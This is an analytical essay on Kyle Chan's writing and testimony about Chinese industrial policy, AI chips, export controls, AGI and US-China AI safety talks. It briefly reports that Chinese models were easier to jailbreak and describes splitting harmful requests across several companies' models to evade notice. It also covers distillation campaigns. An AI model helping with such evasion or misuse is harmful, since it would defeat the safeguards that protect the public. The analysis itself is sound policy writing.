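Kaiser Kuo, who hosts the Sinica Podcast, replied the same day in *On Kyle Chan's NYT Op-Ed*. He praised the essay, thought much of the damage to America was self-inflicted, and guessed Chan had not chosen the headline. On the podcast's site, Chan agreed with Kuo's deeper sociological analysis of the two countries and wished he had included many of the same points. A reader there objected that China probably could not take over world leadership and that its state-driven approach was a handicap. This is the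 more serious disagreement, since Chan and Kuo both assume China's approach works.

In The Wire China's *Kyle Chan on What We Need to Know About China's Industrial Policy*, published on 1 June 2025, Chan said he had not expected Washington and Beijing to reset their trade relations so quickly.

### The RAND report on AI

Five weeks after the essay, Chan published a more cautious forecast through RAND with Gregory Smith, Jimmy Goodrich, Gerard DiPippo and Konstantin Pilz. *Full Stack* (2025) predicted that China would remain "at least a close second" to the United States in AI. The two forecasts are compatible, because the essay covered many industries and a longer period. Still, readers who saw only the essay's headline would have had a very different idea of what Chan thought about AI.

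The report examines what Beijing is doing to become the world leader in AI by 2030 and whether those efforts will work. It covers every layer of the AI stack, from energy and chips to data centres, models and applications.

A national programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing combines energy and data centres, which are at the bottom of the stack. According to FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025), it is building enormous computing clusters in western China, where energy is abundant. This increases the supply of compute, the processing power developers need to train and run AI models.

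Chips get the most conspicuous funding. The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025) puts the registered capital of the third phase of China's state chip fund at 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly six times the size of the new AI fund. Chips are also the layer where money has the most trouble producing success, because the United States and its partners restrict sales of both advanced chips and the machines that make them.

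Local governments also help small companies pay for compute by giving them vouchers for time in data centres. FPRI puts the typical value at $140,000 to $200,000, although Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, has offered to cover up to about $1.1 million. The vouchers let companies test models before they can afford their own machines, and bring customers to data centres that might otherwise go partly unused.

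To help develop AI models, the state supports research, talent and early-stage companies. Chan emphasises laboratories that local governments have set up, such as the Shanghai AI Lab, which do foundational research, help create industry standards and train researchers. Chan and colleagues found that AI use was growing quickly in electric vehicles, robotics, health care and biotechnology. These industries, some of which are in Chan's overlapping chain, give Chinese AI companies domestic customers.

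In the report, Chan and colleagues attribute most of the growth to innovation at private technology companies, and see government support as an addition to an already strong sector. They call some of the policy wasteful, especially the inefficient allocation of AI chips. Limited compute also forces companies to choose between improving their models now and preparing for longer sanctions. For example, a developer might get quicker results by using the foreign chips it already has, but rewriting its software for Chinese chips would make it less dependent on foreign ones.

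Waste is therefore a bigger problem in AI than it was in batteries. A city that backs a bad battery company loses money, but the country can build another factory. If scarce foreign chips go to a company that uses them badly, a better developer may be unable to get others at any price.

### Waste, overcapacity and price wars

Many economists object that such policy wastes money and creates more factories than the market can support. Naughton acknowledged to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that long support for electric vehicles had produced a competitive industry, but he estimated the waste at tens of billions of dollars or more over a decade. He also thought that overinvestment in industrial technology had made it harder for China to deal with its housing crisis and repair its public finances, and that the country would end up with lower productivity.

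Chan concedes much of this. In the same testimony he called China's trial and error "frequently wasteful and inefficient", but said that from Beijing's point of view the country's overall progress justified it. He made the same portfolio argument on Manifold. Naughton's account of the electric car subsidies partly supports him. Early payments to producers were expensive and not very effective, so officials moved towards subsidies for buyers and for sellers that met technical standards, and waste fell.

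But a portfolio can make up for failures only if somebody eventually stops funding them. In *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Leia Wang compares speculative investment to a Chinese children's game in which players pass a flower around until a drum stops, and whoever is holding it loses. Even if the AI bubble leaves useful companies behind, the investors or local governments left holding the failed investments still bear the loss.

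Overcapacity is harder to answer with the portfolio argument, because it can arise when too many projects succeed. If ten provinces each back a carmaker and all ten learn to make good cars, no province has backed a failure, but the country may have several times as many factories as it needs. The companies then cut prices to keep their factories busy. Chan told the commission that Beijing tries to restrain this "vicious competition" through managed competition, the term he had used for China's railway builders. The term fits cars less well, because rival private carmakers have no common parent to keep them balanced.

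Exports can relieve the pressure for a time. In *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, DiPippo, who had also worked with Chan on the AI report, Sine and Lenain (2026) warn that if manufacturing output keeps growing faster than demand in China, other countries will have to absorb the surplus and will increasingly resist with tariffs and industrial policies of their own. Chan told the commission that Chinese overinvestment causes swings in world prices that private foreign companies struggle to survive. This was one of his reasons for recommending American government support. Price wars strengthen the Chinese companies that survive them, but they can also lead foreign governments to close their markets to those companies.

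Chan's planned book could test the portfolio argument more fully than an interview or a hearing allows. Its announced cases are all industries in which China came out ahead, so a fair test would also need to include the failed chip ventures and the decades of disappointing joint ventures in cars that Chan described to the commission.

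## What has he argued about AI since joining Brookings?

Chan joined Brookings in October 2025, eight months after he called export controls "absolutely critical" at the hearing on Made in China 2025. In his first interview there, Brookings asked whether the United States should slow China's technology down or speed up its own. Chan said he had moved from the "run faster" camp to the "run even faster" camp. He thought Washington could slow China in the short run and perhaps, in some ways, in the medium term. He saw no long-run substitute for investing in American strengths, partly because China had used industrial policy to make its economy less vulnerable to American measures.

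This was a change more in urgency than in direction. He explains it in his later work on AI, and his reasons depend heavily on what he thinks Beijing wants from the technology.

### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, to arrive soon. Some think it could then improve itself so fast that the first country to have it would gain a decisive advantage. Chan calls this a "race to the bomb" logic and says it became a key rationale for restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

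In *Does China care about AGI?*, a High Capacity essay of 15 February 2026, Chan argued that Beijing does not think this way. China's 2017 national AI plan mentions AGI once, in passing. The recent "AI+" initiative, which promotes the use of AI across the economy, does not mention it directly, and neither did Xi Jinping at a special Politburo session on AI in 2025. The Chinese term for AGI appears in some official texts, but Chan thinks it usually means general-purpose AI, as opposed to systems that do one job.

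His main evidence for that reading is a 2023 article in the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily. The article is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the passage he quotes equates general AI with "strong AI" that can generalise as people do and solve new problems creatively. That is close to the American meaning, although the passage contains nothing about self-improvement or a decisive national lead.

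Chinese company founders are much more open about AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has called it his company's destination, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects AI to go beyond AGI to a self-improving superintelligence. Chan gives three reasons why officials do not share this focus. They are unsure that today's methods lead to AGI, and even Chinese founders rarely give the short timelines common in America. They also do not assume that the winner takes all, since China has often caught up quickly after others proved that a technology worked. And they treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. Chan writes that nobody "won" the internet and that the question was who could make the most of it.

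He also considered whether Beijing might be hiding an AGI programme. He said he would worry if the government imported as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could get, took over data centres from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent to pool their computing power, or stopped Chinese companies from giving away their best models. In February 2026 he saw none of these signs.

Chan usefully said in advance what would change his mind, but the signs he named fit mainly an American kind of race, with vast numbers of the best chips under central direction. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a different route. It covers AGI initiatives in the city of Wuhan and argues that exposing AI to real-world challenges supports China's "march to general AI". If so, the practical applications that Chan contrasts with AGI could also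 be a way of reaching it. Chan acknowledges such work, listing state-run AGI institutes in Beijing and Chongqing. Still, one city's programme is poor evidence of how soon national leaders expect AGI, or whether they would sacrifice other goals to get it first.

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the same dispute as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The verdict, quoted in the LessWrong post *Comprehensive up to date resources*, favours the Skeptic, especially on government policy. Its reasons are that there is no clear evidence that senior officials expect AGI soon, there is no central project, and the funding gap between Chinese and American labs is enormous. The Believer's best argument is that DeepSeek's rise has changed the conversation in China. The verdict supports Chan, but it is not fully independent support, because he relied on ChinaTalk's research for his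 reading of the Chinese term.

Chan's warning sign, the closing of China's open models, has become harder to interpret since February. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), on that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Chinese lab leaders reported no government pressure to close their models. But there were also public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, argues that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download. By Chan's test, such a closure would be a reason for concern, but it would not prove that Beijing was racing to AGI, because a government might also restrict a model to keep foreigners from using its hacking abilities.

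### Several races at once

On 16 April 2026 Chan testified before the House Select Committee on China at a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Chan (2026) said that Chinese models lagged behind the best American ones by "several months or more" and that American companies had far more money and compute. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. He said the United States would hold the decisive advantage if compute and the race to AGI were all that mattered.

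In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) and the testimony, Chan also argues that Chinese developers compete in other ways, partly because they lack compute and partly because Beijing wants them to. One of these ways is efficiency. Many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the model for each fragment of text and so needs less computation. Chinese labs also store the numbers inside a model less precisely, which saves memory at some risk to performance. American labs use such techniques too, but Chan says Chinese labs depend on them more.

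The second race is for adoption. Most leading Chinese labs release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while most of the best American models require a subscription or a paid connection. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads. Downloads are an imperfect measure of adoption, since a developer can download a free model and never use it, but Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said that the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Chan acknowledges that American companies earn far more directly from their models. But he told Scientific American that the Chinese company Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access to its open-weight Kimi K3 model after other companies start to host it.

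Chan expects China to do especially well at putting AI into physical products, which extends his older argument about overlapping industries to AI. The robot maker Unitree said it had built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data. He told the committee that American companies still lead in self-driving technology and in the AI models that control robots, but may struggle to produce robots on the same scale.

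In the June 2026 Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?*, Chan said the idea of a single race "flattens everything". He described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", and expected the United States to innovate faster in software and China in robots and vehicles. A month earlier, in The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, he had also argued that the two countries have different goals.

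### The race for chips

In chips, by contrast, Chan does see an all-out national effort, which he compares to the Manhattan Project. China is trying to reproduce at home almost the entire supply chain, which elsewhere spans the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and other countries. An AGI programme would need chips more than anything else, so even if Beijing is not racing to AGI now, success in chips would make it much easier to start later.

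Chan told the committee that Chinese companies had 41 per cent of their home market for AI chips in 2025, according to the research firm IDC, and that Huawei made about half of those sales. Nvidia had 90 per cent or more of the market before 2023. The shift is weaker evidence of the quality of Chinese chips than it seems, because American controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China. Chinese chipmakers therefore don't have to match those chips to win customers.

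The main obstacle is manufacturing. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and Chinese chip factories cannot buy them. The factories have to use older machines and print each fine layer in several passes, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of those that work. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the more advanced machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away. Chinese manufacturers still aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within two years.

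### What distillation can explain

The hearing's title implied that Chinese companies had reached the frontier of AI by stealing. Much of that charge concerns distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lab can send a leading model a huge number of questions and train its own model to imitate the answers, without paying for all the research behind them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have reported large distillation campaigns against their models. Anthropic attributed those it found to several Chinese labs, including DeepSeek.

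Chan told the committee that the campaigns were serious and that the United States should prevent them, but that they did not fully explain Chinese progress. He argued that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese labs have published innovations that American researchers recognise as real. He added that as many as half of the researchers at leading AI conferences in 2022 were Chinese. That figure is good evidence of talent, but it may include people who work in the United States.

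Chan returned to the subject after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. In the Brookings podcast *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, he said the narrow gap between K3 and the best American models made it harder to argue that Chinese labs kept up through distillation alone. The gap does not prove that they did more than distill, because a lab that copied well and quickly could also stay close behind. The published techniques are better evidence, since other researchers can test how much they contribute. Chan also thinks distillation is hard to stop, because a large campaign can look much like legitimate use.

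### What export controls can and cannot do

Chan told the committee that the United States should use export controls to keep its technology out of China's military and preserve the lead of its best AI models. He thinks the controls are working in the short term, because Chinese labs cannot get enough advanced chips to train models at the scale American labs do. The Chinese labs have stayed close behind anyway, probably through a mix of efficient design, smuggled chips, computing power abroad and distillation.

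He argues that the controls also help China's chip industry in the longer term. A Chinese lab that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to adapt its software to Huawei's. Huawei then loses both the sale and a demanding customer who could show its engineers what to improve. When Washington blocks the purchase, the lab and Huawei have to solve their problems together. On the June podcast, Chan said China is learning to build a fishing rod instead of buying fish from the United States. He doubted that a single Huawei chip would ever match one of Nvidia's. But Huawei can link many chips into a larger system, and its chips may be good enough to run AI models for customers even if they are poor for training.

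From this he concluded that Washington should use the controls selectively and put most of its effort into AI at home. He still called them a "critical policy tool", but he paid much more attention to their drawbacks than in his brief answer of February 2025.

It is uncertain how much the controls added to China's effort. According to Chan, China founded SMIC, one of its two largest chip manufacturers, in 2000 and announced in 2014 that it wanted to lead the world in chips by 2030. It would presumably have pursued self-sufficiency without American pressure, though more slowly. R. David Edelman, a technology scholar at MIT who appeared on the June podcast with Chan, wondered whether Xi could have found domestic support for such a costly programme without the American restrictions, and thought we might never know.

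The value of a delay also depends on how soon AI will have its largest effects. If those effects come within a few years, a lead now may be worth a stronger Chinese chip industry later. If AI spreads gradually, as electricity did, a short delay is worth much less. Chan explains why Beijing takes the gradual view, but he doesn't give his own forecast for AGI in his February essay or his testimony, so his case for shifting attention away from export controls is incomplete.

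He makes an exception for cyber capabilities, where he thinks the United States should keep its lead. On the podcast, he said it would be bad if China were the first to have a model like Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, and could test it on American defences. But he warned that separating the two countries' AI industries too crudely could hurt the United States, since they exchange researchers and ideas and use each other's models.

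### Investment at home

In his testimony, published by Brookings as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan identified three gaps for American policymakers to fill. The most urgent may be energy. The International Energy Agency expects American data centres to use 426 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than double their 2024 use and about 9 per cent of the country's total demand. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, mostly solar and wind. Chan recommended faster permits, more staff and money to process grid connection requests, and action to ease shortages of transformers and transmission equipment.

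The second gap is in open-weight models. Chan suggested that Washington consider financial or other incentives for American labs to release strong ones, so that developers abroad have an alternative to Chinese models. This conflicts somewhat with his wish to preserve an American lead, because Chinese labs could download the open American models too, and would have even less need to distil closed ones. Chan does not address this in the testimony. A subsidy for models slightly behind the best might be a reasonable compromise.

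He also asked for a larger federal programme to give university and other noncommercial researchers access to compute. Private labs now publish less of their best research and have less reason to pay for work that has no near-term commercial use.

### How big is the American lead?

Three months after Chan told Congress that the US lead was several months or more, Kimi K3 made it look smaller. Shen's South China Morning Post article *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* put the gap at "a matter of weeks". Chan said in July that the gap was much smaller than people had thought and might be narrowing. He thought China might now be "around the corner" from reaching the level of Mythos, which many had expected to take months or more than a year.

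Benchmark scores also point to a smaller gap. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found in October that the best Chinese models scored about 3 per cent lower than their American rivals, compared with about 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. A percentage gap does not translate directly into months, because the last few points on a benchmark may be the hardest to gain.

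Chan's April estimate was within the range that others gave at the time, though his phrase "or more" set no upper limit. Edelman said in June that the lead could be three, six or 18 months, depending on whom you asked. The Bloomberg figures suggest that the lead has shrunk since then, but an overall score does not show how much of it remains in cybersecurity, where Chan most wants to keep it.

### Safety and talks with China

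Chan has said much less about the risks of AI than about competition. His testimony on risk was mainly about people misusing AI for cyberattacks, deepfakes or biological weapons. He warned that terrorists or third countries could combine American and Chinese models, splitting their requests among several companies so that none of them sees the whole plan. The testimony does not cover whether AI systems could escape human control, and in the February essay he describes fears of an intelligence explosion without assessing them. He has said little else about catastrophic risk, apart from joining Elham Tabassi and Thomas Wright on a Brookings podcast in September about runaway AI and whether the United States could slow down without losing to China.

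He has been more specific about cooperation. His last recommendation to the House committee was that the United States and China consider common safety protocols and communication channels where their interests overlap, even while they compete fiercely. He also wanted Washington to urge Chinese labs to improve their safety practices. US government tests had found their models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards. He expected low trust to make all of this difficult.

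In late September the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. Chan discussed the next steps at a Brookings event on 6 October, *How China and the US will regulate AI models for safety* (2026). According to China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in presenting such talks favourably, he proposed "selective sharing", in which the governments would begin with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and leave detailed disclosure rules until later. This would require less trust than a treaty, but it would also let each side withhold its most embarrassing incidents.

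Another speaker, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. Chan wanted the talks to be official because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top" to engage. He hoped the meeting planned for November would lead to a continuing, structured dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders, and he thought both were feasible.
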